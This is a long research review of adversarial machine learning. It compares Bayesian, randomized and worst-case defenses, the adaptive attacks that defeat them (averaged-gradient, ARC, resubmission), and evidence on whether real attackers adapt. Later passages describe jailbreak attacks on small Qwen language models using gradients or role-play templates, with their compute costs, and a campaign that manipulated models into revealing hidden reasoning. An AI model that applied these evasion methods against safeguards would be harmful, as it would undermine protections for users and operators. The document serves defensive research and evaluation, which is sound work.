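The two-route spam example shows why. Suppose the defender tunes her filter to the spammer's current route nine times in ten, and the spammer avoids the filter's current route nine times in ten. Write *P*(A, B) for the probability that the filter is tuned to A while the spammer uses B. Then

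- *P*(A, A) = 9 *P*(B, A), since the defender follows the spammer to A,
- *P*(B, A) = 9 *P*(B, B), since the spammer avoids B,
- *P*(B, B) = 9 *P*(A, B), since the defender follows him to B,
- *P*(A, B) = 9 *P*(A, A), since he avoids A.

Together these equations make *P*(A, A) equal to 6,561 times itself, which no probability distribution allows. The general proof uses the same conflict. The learner's draws require a joint distribution in which high-loss pairs of weights and data are unlikely, while the attacker's draws require one in which they are likely.

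In 2018, one reviewer of *Bayesian Adversarial Learning* asked what the joint posterior was supposed to be. Another noted that the method did little better than its competitors, and slightly worse against small perturbations.

Arce and colleagues stress that their criticism is formal and doesn't concern how well the method works in practice. A defender can still run the sampler, and it may produce a robust network, but she can't justify averaging over the sampled weights by saying they represent what she should believe after seeing the data. The training method of Gallego and colleagues alternates between similar draws, with an attacker who raises the loss and a learner who lowers it, so it seems open to the same objection. Arce and colleagues, two of whom also worked on that method, raise it only against Ye and Zhu.

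### What a consistent model rewards

Arce and colleagues propose a model that does have a posterior. They describe the attack as a stochastic channel, a random process that turns an original image into an altered one, and let its probabilities depend on the network's weights. During training, they pretend that each label came from an altered version of the image that nobody saw. The likelihood of a label is then the average probability that the network gives it over all the alterations the channel might produce:

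*p*(*y*|*x*, *β*) = E<sub>*x′* ~ *p*(*x′*|*x*, *β*)</sub> *p*(*y*|*x′*, *β*)

This likelihood penalizes a network only lightly for failing against one of several attacks. Suppose two attacks are equally likely, and the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 under one and 0.01 under the other. The average probability is 0.455, so the loss (its negative natural logarithm) is 0.79. Computing the loss for each attack and then averaging gives 2.36. The loss under the worse attack is 4.61.

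| What the defender minimizes | Loss in this example |
|---|---|
| Loss of the average probability | 0.79 |
| Average of the losses | 2.36 |
| Worst loss | 4.61 |

In the gradient that Arce and colleagues derive for the exact likelihood, each simulated attack has a weight proportional to the probability of the correct label under that attack. In the example, 99% of the weight goes to the attack that the network already handles well. This weighting makes sense if the defender believes her channel is accurate and wants to explain the labels, but she wants the opposite weighting if the attacker can choose the attack.

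In practice, they train on the average of the losses because it is easier to optimize. They present this average as an approximation of the exact objective and a lower bound on it. For a defender who worries about informed attackers, training on the average is safer than training on the exact objective.

They prove that adversarial training is a limiting case of their model, in which the channel always produces the worst attack and a single set of weights replaces a distribution over weights. They also prove that defending during training and defending during use generally lead to different predictions. Neither result implies that a random channel is better than a worst-case one, and none of their formal results guarantees robustness.

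### A large gain over a weak baseline

The experiments in the 2025 paper seem to strongly favor attack distributions. Arce and colleagues trained Bayesian neural networks on handwritten digits and attacked them by changing each image by a Euclidean distance of up to 2, measured across all pixels. They tried three main versions of the channel. The first adds random noise to a one-step gradient attack. The second is a mixture that adds nothing but noise 40% of the time and otherwise picks one of three one-step attacks with different aims. The third uses a separate network trained to produce attacks.

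| Training method | No attack | One-step attack | 50-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 96% | 32% | 6% |
| Adversarial training | 87% | 44% | 14% |
| One-step attacks plus noise | 96% | 81% | 67% |
| Mixture of noise and attacks | 97% | 86% | 70% |
| Attacks from a second network | 96% | 81% | 60% |

These percentages are accuracy on test images. With each of the three random channels, the network was as accurate on clean images as the undefended network, and far more accurate under attack than with adversarial training. Half the training images for the noisy one-step channel were clean, as in ordinary adversarial training. When Arce and colleagues trained that channel only on attacked images, accuracy fell to 84% on clean images and 58% under the 50-step attack.

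However, how well adversarial training works depends on the attacks it uses, and the baseline here also used a single gradient step, without any randomness. The version by Madry and colleagues, which withstood the 2018 tests, uses many steps. The experiment therefore compares training on random one-step attacks with training on fixed one-step attacks, and doesn't test training against the worst-case attack.

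Even for one-step training, 14% is low. Ding and colleagues mention earlier work that found one-step adversarial training as effective as multi-step training if each attack starts from a random point. Their own baseline did this and classified 99% of attacked digits correctly. They used a different network and a different size limit, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but it seems likely that a random start would have helped the weaker baseline too. The large improvement from adding noise may come from fixing this known problem, which doesn't require any beliefs about attackers.

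Other results suggest a problem with the adversarial training baseline. Under an attack that tries to make the network uncertain, adversarial training reached 79% and the undefended network 89%. Arce and colleagues also tested the methods on predicting numbers, including California house prices. On the house prices, the 50-step attack raised the undefended network's typical error from 0.20 to 0.43 and the adversarially trained network's from 0.31 to 1.69. The mixture's error reached 0.52, slightly worse than no defense, and the version with a second network reached 0.41. On two other data sets, both versions did much better than the undefended network.

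The test attacks are reasonable, but they may not be the strongest available. Arce and colleagues don't specify how the attacks handled the average over the network's random weights. They also report each attack separately, so using the strongest attack on each image could lower all the accuracies. One of their attacks uses its last 25 steps to increase the network's uncertainty. It left the undefended network with 53% accuracy, while plain PGD left it with 6%.

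The mixture's probabilities are also still a problem. Its average loss under the 50-step attack was 2.88, whereas ignoring the image and giving each of the ten digits a probability of 10% would result in a loss of 2.30. The mixture still picks the right digit 70% of the time, but its confident mistakes raise its average loss above that of uniform guessing.

### What a fair comparison would need

None of these experiments shows that training against a distribution of attacks beats well-executed worst-case training when the attacker knows the defense. Adversarial training with one-step attacks clearly beat Abram when the attacks had a random start, but it lost to the methods of Arce and colleagues when the attacks had no random start. Gallego and colleagues may have found a real improvement, but their experiment can't show whether the attacker distribution caused it.

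A better experiment would compare multi-step adversarial training with training on random attacks, using the same network, penalties and amount of compute. It would attack the complete averaged classifier and count an image as correct only if every attack failed. Compute matters because the best practical argument for training against a distribution is that its attacks need so little of it. Training on the mixture took 4.7 milliseconds per batch of images, compared with 2.5 for ordinary training, while a 50-step attack needs about 50 gradient calculations per batch. If training on random one-step attacks came close to multi-step training with a fraction of the compute, many defenders would want it even if it never did better.

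Beliefs about attackers could also enter training in a way that none of these experiments tries. Worst-case training requires a limit on how much the attacker can change, and a defender may be unsure where to set it. She could give each possible limit *ε* a probability and minimize

Σ<sub>*ε*</sub> *p*(*ε*) max<sub>*x′* within *ε* of *x*</sub> *L*(*β*, *x′*, *y*)

She would still prepare for the worst attack within each limit. The probabilities would represent her uncertainty about something like how much a forger can alter a check before a bank clerk notices. An attacker who knew these probabilities would gain nothing beyond what each maximum already allows for.

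## Do Bayesian networks and randomized defenses hold against an attacker who knows them?

Nobody seems to have published a full adaptive test of a classifier built on an attacker distribution, but researchers have run such tests on two related defenses. In a Bayesian neural network, the defender averages over her uncertainty about the weights. In a randomized defense, she makes random choices that the attacker can't foresee. Supporters of both have argued that a model is harder to attack when it changes with every random draw.

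### Aiming at an average

To alter an image, an attacker usually follows the gradient of the network's loss. A Bayesian network has a different gradient for every set of weights. The defender typically draws a few dozen sets and averages their predictions, so the gradient from a single draw may point in a direction that has little effect on the others. An attacker who knows this can draw many sets of weights himself. If *f*(*x′*, *β*) is the prediction for the altered image *x′* with weights *β*, he can then try to raise either

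- the average loss, E[*L*(*f*(*x′*, *β*), *y*)], or
- the loss of the average prediction, *L*(E[*f*(*x′*, *β*)], *y*).

These can lead to different attacks. Suppose there are two possible labels and three draws of the weights, and the attacker is choosing between two changes to an image:

| Change | Probability of the correct label in each draw | Average probability | Average loss | Loss of the average |
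|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.001, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.60 | 2.37 | 0.51 |
| Second | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

If the attacker maximizes the average loss, he picks the first change, which fools one draw completely but leaves the averaged prediction correct. The second change fools the averaged prediction, which is the one the defender uses. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, therefore recommend attacking the loss of the average prediction. The average loss was the safer choice for the defender in training because it penalizes every failure, but an attacker gains nothing from fooling one draw if the averaged prediction stays correct.

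### Adversarial training with random weights

In 2018, Liu and colleagues combined adversarial training with a Bayesian network and called the result Adv-BNN. Their test attack drew new weights at every step and followed the gradient from that one draw. Zimmermann (2019), in *Comment on Adv-BNN*, averaged the gradient over many draws at each step instead. These are the accuracies on STL-10, a collection of color photographs, for two limits on how much the attacker may change each pixel:

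| Network | No attack | One draw, small limit | Averaged, small limit | One draw, large limit | Averaged, large limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, adversarially trained | 53.9% | 30.6% | 30.6% | 10.8% | 10.8% |
| Adv-BNN | 59.9% | 37.6% | 30.3% | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Adv-BNN trained on averaged attacks | 53.2% | 38.2% | 31.2% | 31.2% | 13.4% |

(The ordinary network has no random weights, so the two attacks are the same for it.)

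Adv-BNN's lead of 7 to 10 points disappeared once the attack accounted for the randomness by targeting the average loss. Zimmermann had also tuned the ordinary network's training, which made it more robust than the baseline that Liu and colleagues reported. Training Adv-BNN on this averaged attack restored a lead of one to three points, which might just reflect the choice of settings. Attacking the averaged prediction instead might lower the Bayesian figures further.

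### Is a Bayesian network robust without adversarial training?

Other researchers made the bolder claim that averaging over weights makes a network robust even without training on attacks. Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks*, tested this on photographs of German traffic signs. A multi-step gradient attack cut an ordinary network's accuracy to 2%, while the Bayesian networks stayed between 73% and 79%. They listed this as a white-box attack, but they computed the altered images on the ordinary network, so the attack was white-box only for that network.

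Feng and colleagues checked the code of four other papers that claimed robustness and found errors in each. Two had reported 97% accuracy on handwritten digits under a 40-step attack. The attack in those papers averaged the gradients from separate random draws of the weights. The networks' internal scores were also so large that the computation overflowed and many gradients came out as zero. With both problems fixed, accuracy was 2.2%. In a third paper, the attacker had used only one random draw of the weights, as in the original test of Adv-BNN.

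A more mundane error appeared in all four. The networks already produced probabilities, but standard attack code expects raw scores and converts them to probabilities with the softmax function. Applying softmax twice distorts the loss the attacker is trying to raise. With ten classes, a predicted probability of 100% becomes 23%.

Feng and colleagues then ran their own tests on four kinds of Bayesian network. Three use approximations that make the calculation feasible for large networks. The fourth uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which draws weights from the exact posterior distribution if it runs for long enough, but is practical only for networks with up to a few hundred thousand weights. It matters here because a supporter could otherwise blame any failure on the approximation. These are the accuracies under a 40-step attack on the averaged prediction:

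| Method | Handwritten digits | Pictures of clothing | Small color photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.6% | 6.7% | not tested |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.5% | 5.4% | 4.2% |
| Variational inference over weights | 0.6% | 5.5% | 5.3% |
| Variational inference over functions | 0.6% | 5.5% | 5.2% |
| Ordinary network | 1.1% | 8.0% | 4.7% |

All of these networks were over 92% accurate without an attack. None had adversarial training, so their failure under attack is unsurprising. But the Bayesian networks did no better than the ordinary ones, which counts against the claim. Tests with smaller changes to the images also showed no significant difference between the two kinds.

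### Attacks on the uncertainty itself

A Bayesian network might still be useful if it reported high uncertainty about altered images, so that the defender could reject them. The one detector that Carlini and Wagner had not considered completely broken in 2017 used this approach. Feng and colleagues tested it with equal numbers of clean and attacked images. They rejected the most uncertain images first, measured accuracy on the rest, and averaged the result over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. A perfect detector would score about 87.5%, random rejection 50%, and a detector that rejected every clean image first 12.5%.

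Their attack used 40 steps to make the prediction wrong and another 40 to make the network confident. On handwritten digits, the three approximate methods scored between 18% and 27%, much worse than random rejection. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo scored 60%, so it kept some ability to detect attacks on digits, although Feng and colleagues describe all the methods as failing. On pictures of clothing, its score fell to 41%.

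In a third task, the network had to detect images that didn't belong to any class it was trained on, such as a picture of a shoe shown to a digit classifier. The attacker altered only these foreign images, to make the network confident about them. The approximate methods' scores fell from about 84% to between 15% and 20% on the same scale, and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo's fell to 47%. Exact inference seems to give better uncertainty estimates under attack, but a defender still couldn't rely on them.

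The ARA researchers have developed attacks of this kind too. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, let the attacker choose a target for any average that the defender computes from her predictions, such as a price, an expected utility or a measure of uncertainty. If *μ*(*x′*) is that average and *G* the target, he minimizes (*μ*(*x′*) − *G*)², whose gradient is

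2 (*μ*(*x′*) − *G*) ∇*μ*(*x′*)

Both factors are averages over random weights. Estimating them from the same draws would correlate their errors and bias the gradient, so the attacker uses separate draws for each. In a second version of the attack, he tries to give the whole predictive distribution a chosen shape.

In one demonstration, a winery reports slightly false chemical measurements to a rating agency that uses a small Bayesian network. The attack raised the predicted probability that the wine's quality exceeds 7.5 from almost zero to over 0.9. In another demonstration, small changes to handwritten digits made a network so uncertain about them that its uncertainty hardly distinguished them from images of letters. Making the network confident about the letters took larger changes.

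### When a mixture beats every single classifier

Randomized defenses have a better theoretical case, as the coin flip between two spam filters in the two-route example illustrates. Meunier and colleagues give a similar example that can be checked by hand. Half of all inputs are harmless and lie at 0 on a line. The other half are harmful, split equally between −1 and 1. An attacker who wants to cause any kind of mistake can move each input by up to 1. One classifier flags everything left of −½, and the other flags everything right of ½.

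Without an attack, each classifier is wrong 25% of the time. Under attack, each is wrong every time, because the attacker moves the harmful inputs to 0 and the harmless ones to whichever side the classifier flags. If the defender flips a coin to choose a classifier for each input, the harmful ones still get through, but a harmless one is flagged only half the time, whichever side the attacker moves it to. Her error rate falls to 75%. She needs the coin only because the attacker can respond to her choice of classifier. If she knew that he always moved harmless inputs to the right, she could cut her error rate to 50% by always using the left-hand classifier.

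The example also suggests a general condition. Suppose the defender runs her first classifier with probability *q*, which is at least one half, and her second with probability 1 − *q*. Let

- *E* be the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool either classifier, but not both with the same change,
- *O*₁ be the share on which he can fool only the first,
- *O*₂ be the share on which he can fool only the second.

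Compared with always running the first classifier, mixing removes (1 − *q*)(*E* + *O*₁) of her losses and adds (1 − *q*)*O*₂, so it helps only if *E* + *O*₁ is larger than *O*₂. Inputs on which one change fools both classifiers don't affect the comparison, since she loses those either way.

*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* tried to build such a mixture for small color photographs. The first network was adversarially trained. The second was an ordinary network trained on images that fool the first, and the defender ran it 20% of the time. The test attack used these odds to maximize the exact average loss, so it was adaptive and had no sampling error. The mixture was 55% accurate under this attack, compared with 42% for an adversarially trained network alone.

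### An attack that fooled the evaluators

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, showed that the average loss is a bad target for an attacker to optimize against this kind of defense. In the example on the line, the two classifiers' gradients at 0 are equally strong, but the first points the attacker left and the second points him right. If he follows their average, he stays at 0 and concludes that the defense works, although a move in either direction would succeed half the time.

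In that example, the attacker could escape by starting from a random point. On real networks, Dbouk and Shanbhag tried random starts and ten restarts, and the attack got slightly weaker. The change that maximizes the average loss may fool neither network, even when a different change would fool one of them.

Their own attack, ARC, takes each network in turn, finds the shortest route to a wrong answer, and adds a step in that direction to the change it has built so far. It keeps the step if the mixture's expected accuracy doesn't rise. When they repeated the mixture experiment with a small network, the mixture's accuracy was 61.1% under the old attack and 40.7% under ARC. The adversarially trained network alone scored 45.7%. Under ARC, the mixture did worse than that single network on every architecture and data set they report, and it was most accurate when it always used the adversarially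 trained network.

The mixture in this experiment used that network about 90% of the time. If the second network failed on every attacked image, the mixture would score 90% of 45.7%, or about 41%, which is almost exactly what Dbouk and Shanbhag measured. So the second network seems to have contributed nothing under attack. *O*₂ in the condition above was large because the attacker could fool the second network on many images that the first still got right.

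This doesn't refute the theorem that a better mixture exists, because the theorem assumes the defender can find the exact best attack on her first classifier and the best classifier against that attack. The experiment approximated both with ordinary training.

Averaging was the right correction for Adv-BNN but not for the randomized mixture, because the two defenses use their networks differently. A Bayesian network combines many predictions into one, so the attacker has to change the combined prediction. A randomized mixture runs only one network per input, so the attacker has to fool a set of networks whose total probability of being chosen is as high as possible.

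### Trying again

Even if a mixture has the right odds and good components, its worst-case loss usually refers to one attempt. In the two-route example, an informed spammer gets past the coin flip 45% of the time. If he writes a new message for each attempt, and each attempt has the same independent chance, the probability that at least one of *N* messages gets through is 1 − 0.55<sup>*N*</sup>:

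| Attempts | Coin flip | Filter always tuned to A, spammer uses route B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 80% |
| 2 | 70% | 96% |
| 3 | 83% | 99% |
| 5 | 95% | over 99.9% |

The coin flip's advantage shrinks from 35 percentage points to five. A spammer who wants to deliver a million messages still depends on the per-message rate, so the coin flip cuts his volume by almost half, but it does little more than delay a fraudster who needs only one success.

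An attacker may not have to write new messages. A fixed filter gives an identical message the same verdict every time, so resending a blocked message is pointless. If a coin flip picks the filter each time, he can resend the message until the other filter comes up. Any message that at least one filter misses will eventually get through, which in this example is between 80% and 90% of messages. Against this attacker, the coin flip is no better than the fixed filter and possibly worse.

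An attacker can resubmit the same input to a randomized classifier until it makes a mistake. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023), Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues call this the "Nag Factor", after research on children who keep asking their parents for something. If the classifier is right about an input with probability *p*, it is right *N* times in a row with probability *p*<sup>*N*</sup>. They measured the effect on randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote. Even with 100 copies, accuracy fell as the attacker resubmitted the same images. It didn't fall this way for a version that used the same noise every time.

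Lucas and colleagues tested whether fixed noise helps an attacker by providing a fixed target to study. They used gradients to attack random and fixed versions of three defenses. Smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of an image, was about equally robust in both versions once it used five or more copies. A defense that nudges each image toward more typical ones had nearly identical robustness in both. The third defense, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and removes it with an image generator. It scored 88% with fresh noise and 67% with fixed noise, so randomness seemed to help here.

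However, DiffPure did just as well when it only alternated among three noise patterns. Three patterns leave an attacker little to guess, so the changing noise may have confused the attack without giving much real protection. Lucas and colleagues advise defenders to avoid randomness where they can, and to publish a fixed version for testing where they can't. This advice is a problem for smoothing, whose mathematical guarantee depends on fresh noise.

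A defender who wants to keep the coin flip could compute it from the message and a secret key, so that identical messages always go to the same filter. The spammer would then have to change the message to get a new flip. That may take him only a second, so she would also need to limit his attempts.

### Keys and designs

Under the strict standard, the attacker knows everything about the defense except fresh random draws and replaceable keys. Carlini and colleagues explain that a fixed random vector added to the network's output doesn't qualify as a secret. An attacker who knows what the output should be can subtract it from the output he sees and recover the vector.

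A defender can replace a leaked key in seconds, but a defense's design and training data are much harder to replace. Arce and colleagues report conflicting results on how much not knowing them weakens an attack. In the wine example, an attacker who didn't know the network's architecture did almost as well as one who knew everything. With only a third of the training data, the attacker missed the target value of 3 by 0.73, a less accurate but still useful attack. In a simple simulated regression, however, an attacker with different data and a different prior never raised the model's uncertainty, whatever the size of the change.

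A likely explanation is that a model like this becomes uncertain far from its training data, and an attacker who has never seen that data doesn't know which way to change an input. Arce and colleagues conclude that secrecy could help, but only as a partial solution.

They also describe how an attacker could gradually weaken this secrecy. He lists the models the defender might be using, assigns each a probability, and attacks the average of their predictions. After each output he sees from the real model, he updates the probabilities with Bayes's theorem. This is the ARA approach with the roles reversed, and the attack improves with every query. The defender can respond by retraining on new data, but that takes far more work than changing a key.

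### Which lessons apply to attacker distributions

The failure of Bayesian networks is weak evidence against ARA, because a distribution over weights contains no information about attackers. Even a defender who computed that distribution exactly couldn't learn from it that somebody will alter the next input.

If the attacks on Gallego and colleagues' averaged classifier targeted only one of its networks, they had the same flaw as the original test of Adv-BNN. Correcting that flaw lowered Adv-BNN's measured accuracy by 7 to 13 points.

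ACRA has a small Nag Factor of its own. It estimates its attack probabilities from 1,000 random simulations, so a message close to the threshold could be blocked on one attempt and delivered on the next. A defender can prevent this by using the same random numbers for every message. She loses nothing by doing so, because the simulation noise was not intended as a defense.

The case for a coin flip doesn't extend to using a probability distribution over attackers. A defender may be very unsure what spammers want, but if she turns her beliefs into a fixed filter, a spammer with a copy of it knows exactly what will happen to each message. To make him uncertain, she has to randomize, and as the two-route example showed, a fixed attacker model never gives her a reason to.

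She could, however, include persistence in her model of the attacker. Suppose she flips the coin and believes that half of informed spammers make one attempt and the other half make five. Then 45% of the first group and 95% of the second get at least one message through, which is 70% overall. If she instead assumed that every spammer makes three attempts, the average, she would expect 83%.

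## Do real attackers know the defense and adapt to it?

A defender who plans for informed spammers needs to know how common they are. In the two-route example, the coin flip helps only if more than 37.5% of attackers adapt. Several groups of researchers think the real share is far lower, and that white-box tests lead defenders to prepare for a kind of attacker they will rarely face.

### The case against the white-box test

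Rios Insua and colleagues consider gray-box attacks the most common kind in security, because each side keeps some information to itself. They accept that white-box analysis can be useful when the defender moves first and the attacker has time to study the defender's system, but they doubt the attacker would learn everything about it even then.

Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, object to requiring designers to show that a detector can't be evaded by an attacker who knows about it. Any detector catches more attacks if it is allowed more false alarms, so a requirement that doesn't mention false alarms is incomplete. They argue that if false alarms must stay at a tolerable level, the requirement may be "theoretically impossible" to meet, because the attacker knows everything about the detector, including its threshold, while the defender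 knows nothing about the attacker. In security-sensitive settings, an attacker could get that knowledge only from an insider, and companies have other protections against insiders, such as restricting access and monitoring staff.

Miller and colleagues would rather test against an attacker who knows the classifier but not the detector. He can learn the classifier by sending inputs and looking at the outputs. He can't do this with the detector if the defender never reveals when it flags an input. He could build his own detector and practice on that, but they knew of no evidence that attacks developed this way also work against the real one.

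They report results for one such detector on small color photographs. Larger changes to an image fool the classifier more often but are easier to detect, so the attacker does best with medium-sized changes. At that size, about 13% of his images fooled the classifier and escaped detection when he didn't know the detector, and about 25% did when he knew it.

Comparing the percentages understates the gap between those two attackers. An attacker with a copy of the detector can test his images privately and send only one that works. If he has ten images, each with an independent 25% chance of working, he has a 94% chance of finding at least one that does, and the defender never sees the failures. Without a copy, he has to send each image and risk an alarm. The 25% may also be too low, because it comes from the detector's designers, and designers' own attacks have often been weak.

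In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, and found no incident that involved gradients. They also obtained data from a security company's phishing detector, which had given uncertain results for about 9,000 web pages in July 2022. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, the phishers had used decades-old tricks.

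Apruzzese and colleagues add that a real defense is rarely a single model. Facebook's spam filter, for example, has several layers that combine machine learning with other techniques. The first layers block attacks that depend on volume, and deep learning is used mostly in the last. The spammer doesn't find out immediately whether a message was blocked. Even with a perfect copy of one network, he couldn't tell whether his message would get through.

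Researchers still make this argument about network intrusion detectors, which look for attacks in network traffic. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that outsiders have neither the detector's gradients nor a way to query it, and that they can't change traffic features freely because the features constrain one another. It considers changes made without any knowledge of the model the more practical threat. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) makes a similar case, especially for detectors whose models keep changing.

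### Adapting without gradients

An attacker can adapt without computing a gradient. Rios Insua and colleagues give the example of fraudsters who learn that large transactions attract attention and split them into smaller ones.

Apruzzese and colleagues describe a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector they couldn't see, using as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team needed 608, and both relied only on their own expertise. The contestants were security enthusiasts, not criminals, but the result suggests that a skilled person can beat a hidden detector within a few hundred queries.

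Gradients mainly save an attacker time. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), a study of Gmail's malware detection, used a gradient attack on one component to fool the production classifier. It acknowledges the claim that real attackers don't work this way, but argues that they could run much the same search by trying random changes and keeping the best. Researchers ran this test, so it shows that the weakness existed but not that any criminal had found it.

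In *The Adaptive Arms Race*, Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023) studied attackers who see only the classifier's decisions. Given enough queries, such attacks can be as effective as white-box ones. They require long series of similar queries, which a defense called Blacklight tries to detect. An earlier attack had beaten Blacklight by using its rejections as feedback. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues beat it without seeing any rejections, using an attack that adjusted its own settings through trial and error. This makes it less likely that a defender can protect a detector by hiding what it catches.

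They remark that "real attackers will compute gradients after all", meaning gradients of the attacker's own strategy, estimated from the target's responses. Their experiments were on image classifiers and did not measure how many attackers would go to this trouble. Monitoring still has some promise, since a new defense of theirs fully withstood the earlier attack.

### Why test against someone who may never come?

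Knowledge of a defense spreads when staff change jobs and when companies publish papers about their systems. *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* notes that academic papers generally describe the architecture, training process, defense and exact data, which is nearly everything an attacker needs to build a copy.

Attacks also spread, which matters more. Suppose an expert spends 200 hours finding a way past a filter, then sells it to a thousand spammers. That is 12 minutes of expert work per spammer, and the buyers don't need to understand the method. A defender who surveyed spammers before the sale would correctly conclude that almost none could break her filter, but that conclusion would be of little use to her a week later.

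The other reply is that a worst-case test measures the defense without requiring a guess about who will attack it. If an attack gets 25% of altered images past a detector, that stays true until the defender changes the detector. A bypass rate among typical attackers also depends on who is attacking, so it can become wrong when the attackers change, even if the detector doesn't.

This also answers much of Miller and colleagues' complaint. They are right that a pass-or-fail test may be impossible to pass, but a defender can still use it to compare two detectors that both fail, one on 25% of attacks and the other on 100%, as long as their false alarm rates are equal. She would still need to know which attackers to expect in order to decide how much the better detector is worth.

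### What the records leave out

The best recent evidence about actual attackers on AI systems comes from the companies they attack. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations by suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals, spyware vendors and others that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to the report, sophisticated and persistent actors "continuously test our safeguards" and try to get around them. These attackers adapt, but nothing suggests that they had the model's weights.

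OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 2026, describes people who wanted the reasoning that OpenAI's models keep out of their final answers, probably to train other models. They used ordinary interactions to manipulate the models into reproducing the hidden reasoning, without breaking any encryption or getting into a database. So they knew the protection existed and designed an attack around it without inside access.

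These reports show that adaptive attackers exist, but not how common they are. Anthropic writes that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones it has found. That selection probably makes attackers look more sophisticated than they are on average. But a company can only report the attackers it catches, and the ones who adapt best are the hardest to catch.

The two-route example shows how large this second bias can be. A filter tuned to A catches 20% of the messages from spammers who adapt and 76% of the messages from those who don't. If a share *s* of spammers adapt and all send equally many messages, their share of the messages she catches is

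0.2*s* / (0.2*s* + 0.76(1 − *s*))

| Share of spammers who adapt | Their share of the spam she catches | Their share of the spam she misses |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 27% |
| 37.5% | 14% | 67% |

She should already switch to the coin flip when adaptive spammers make up only 14% of what she catches. To work out *s* from her records, she has to know her filter's 20% success rate against spammers who adapt to it, which she can only learn from an adaptive test. So even a defender who rejects the white-box standard in favor of a realistic attacker distribution needs something close to a white-box test to estimate that distribution.

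The evidence that attackers don't compute gradients has the same problem. Apruzzese and colleagues examined pages that the phishing detector was uncertain about, but a successful gradient attack could make a detector confident that a page is harmless, which would keep the page out of their sample. A public database of incidents also leaves out attacks that nobody noticed. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet prove their claim.

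Some records overcount real attacks. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world attacks, mostly from a public list kept by MITRE, an American research organization. Academics had carried out some of these attacks without malice, sometimes against production systems, and it was unclear who else would want to. No field study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured what share of spammers, fraudsters or malware authors adapt to the filters they face.

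Government agencies see a wider range of attacks. On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining hacking software designed for security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. This made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. But the weaknesses they exploited weren't new, and the tools gave them no capability that typical attackers didn't already have.

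These are mostly attacks on ordinary computer systems, and the NCSC's account depends on victims who notice an attack and report it. The account is evidence about how much effort an attempt takes, which fits the agency's annual review, but it doesn't show that anyone has studied a machine-learning filter. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC considers AI unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. An ARA analyst would therefore keep the attacker's goals the same and reduce the effort assumed for each attempt. That reduction could matter a good deal if a few hundred attempts are enough to beat a hidden detector.

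### Testing at several budgets

One compromise is to test what an attacker can achieve with a given amount of effort. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend threat models based on cost, since attackers choose the cheapest method that works. They see value in defenses that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, who are more common. They found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, and only three gave a cost in dollars.

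In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to attacks that try to make language models comply with harmful requests. They let each attack make up to ten attempts per request. After each attempt, they recorded the share of requests on which the attack had succeeded and the average computation it had used. Plotting one against the other gives a risk-compute curve, which they summarize by the computation at which the attack has succeeded on half the requests, much as cryptographers rate a cipher by the work required to break it.

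The table gives this figure, in trillions of arithmetic operations, for an attack that uses gradients and for one that just wraps the request in a stock template, such as a role-play:

| Model | Gradient attack | Templates |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 174 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 400 | 23 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | never reached half | 21 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, with extra safety training | 189 | 25 |

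The gradient attack took 20 times as many resources on the largest Qwen2.5 model as on the smallest, while templates took less than three times as many. The extra safety training made the gradient attack easier and the templates slightly harder. At least in this case, real attackers who can choose have a good reason to use templates instead of computing gradients.

The amounts are too small to deter anyone, however. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran the gradient attack on 200 requests in three to ten hours on one graphics card, or one to three minutes and a few cents per request. They tested only small open models. None of their attacks was designed around a particular defense, so adaptive attackers might pay even less.

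Skill and patience are harder to buy and to measure. In the phishing contest, the team that won with 320 queries submitted its solution last, while the team that used 608 submitted first. The winners may have saved queries by taking more time, in which case the ranking by queries was wrong about which attack took more effort.

A tester can also vary what the attacker knows. A translucent-box attacker knows everything except the model's exact parameters, so he can train one copy of the model and attack that. *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* recommends a stronger attack, in which he trains many copies, looks for an input that fools several of them at once, and sends it only if it also fools enough of the other copies he has held back. This worked significantly better than attacking a single copy, so a defense that resists a translucent-box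 attacker who trains one copy may still fail against one who trains many.

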